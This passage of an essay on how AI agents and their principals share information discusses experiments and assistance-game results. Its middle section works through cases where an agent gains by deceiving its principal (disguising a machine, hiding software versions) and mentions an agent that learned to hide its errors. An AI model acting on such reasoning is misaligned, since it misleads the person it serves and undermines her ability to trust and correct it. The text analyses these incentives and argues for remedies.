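An agent could also show the person its guess about her goal, so that she can notice if it is wrong. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this with 279 participants. In their game, the participant walks to one of several stations, and an agent called the fetcher has to guess which one and bring the right tool. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and a third never saw it.

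All three groups needed about the same number of steps and amount of time. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the display still improved how people perceived the collaboration, but the evidence for this is weak because satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. Their conclusion rests on participants' written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. In these comments, 36 percent of those without the display said they were confused about the fetcher's behaviour, while 49 percent of those who always had it described trying to influence the fetcher.

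The display may have added little information. When the participant steps away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the rest. It commits to a station once its probability is above 0.95. If two stations are equally likely, a single step away from one raises the other's probability to 0.952. One clear step was therefore enough to reveal the goal, and participants could see from the fetcher's movements that it had identified the goal.

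The information also went in the less useful direction, from the fetcher to the participant. Only the participant knew the goal, and they had no way to state it. A button for naming the station would have removed the fetcher's need to guess.

### When an agent gains by hiding something

If the person can't tell the agent her goal, even an agent that shares it may do best to deceive her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* includes an example in which a person runs two jobs on a computing cluster. She chooses between two machines for the first job, and the agent chooses for the second. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. The agent doesn't know either preference.

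Suppose both machines available for the first job have ordinary processors, of different brands. If the agent shows her the truth, she picks her favourite brand, which tells the agent nothing about the preference that matters for the second job. The agent can instead make one of the two look like a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals that preference, but she gets her favourite brand only by chance. With the paper's values of 1 for the right machine on the first job and 10 on the second, and even odds on each preference, the average results are:

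| | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shows the truth | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The agent disguises a machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She tells the agent what she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A channel that carries messages only from the agent to the person wouldn't remove the agent's incentive to interfere here, because only she knows the missing fact. In another of the paper's examples, a person is choosing a version of CUDA to install from a list, and only the agent knows which versions work with her other software. If the agent can't tell her, its best policy is to hide the versions that don't work, but if it can, it doesn't need to hide anything. The paper proves that with free, unlimited messages in both directions, some optimal plan involves no interference, even if the person takes what she sees at face value and picks what she likes best.

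The proof also assumes that each side understands the other's messages. If the effort of answering the agent's question lowered the person's total by more than 0.5, the disguise would again have the higher total in the table. The total leaves out how she would feel about being tricked, and one answer about a lasting preference could guide many later jobs. A developer who wants an honest agent should therefore make it easy for people to state their preferences, and not rely on the shared goal.

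An agent that has no private information never needs to interfere with a person who responds optimally. For example, suppose an installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the person should never run the experiment. If the agent turns logging on, the person can run the experiment only after a successful installation, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best agent in this game therefore reveals its errors, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' similar example learned to hide them when it was trained on approval.

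People who make mistakes are a separate reason to show less. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0 and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual states the exact values, while a short summary states only which setting is better. She chooses by the logistic formula with a slope of 1, so she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

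- With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 percent of the time when the right setting is worth 7 but only 73 percent when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86.
- With the summary, she expects the right setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98 percent of the time, for an average of 3.93.

Better communication doesn't remove this incentive, because neither side has a fact that the other lacks. The gain is small and depends on her being fairly reliable. At a slope of 0.5, where she makes more mistakes, the manual is better (3.71 against 3.52). An agent could also avoid withholding anything by showing her the summary and letting her open the manual.

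### What to exchange, and when

As with asking a question, passing on a fact is worthwhile if the expected gain outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the principal would refuse the six o'clock flight only because she is counting on the eight o'clock one, which has been cancelled, and would then miss a trip worth 40 to her. Mentioning the cancellation has an expected gain of 12, and she only has to read one sentence. The aircraft's model number is also easy to supply, but almost nobody would change their answer because of it.

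The same calculation suggests that the two sides should speak at different times. The principal's goal helps most when she states it early, as in Gulati and colleagues' experiments, because her answer to a finished proposal already reflects it. The agent should include what it knows about the world in its proposal, since she can't take it into account otherwise. If neither side knows the deciding fact and the agent can easily undo the action, trying it may take less effort than any discussion, as in the puzzle with the bins.

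An agent rarely knows these probabilities, but a developer can estimate them from past decisions. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Should I stay or should I show?* by having some people judge cases with an extra piece of information and others judge the same cases without it. Their software learns which kinds of case the information helps with and shows it only in those cases. On benchmark data, this led to better decisions than always or never showing it.

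The method can still do harm if its estimates are poor. If they are typically off by 10 percentage points and the software shows the information in a quarter of cases, people could make up to 5 more errors per hundred decisions than if they never saw it, according to Giacchetta and colleagues' formula. That limit would halve if the software showed the information only when it estimated an improvement of at least 10 points.

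In two experiments, participants did better on one task when the software chose when to show them advice than when they chose for themselves, and about equally well on the other. A comparison with what they could have achieved by following the advice suggests that the results were uneven partly because participants followed it less when it appeared automatically than when they had requested it. That favours leaving most details for the principal to open if she wants them. But the agent has to volunteer facts she has no reason to ask about, such as the cancellation of a flight she thinks is still running.
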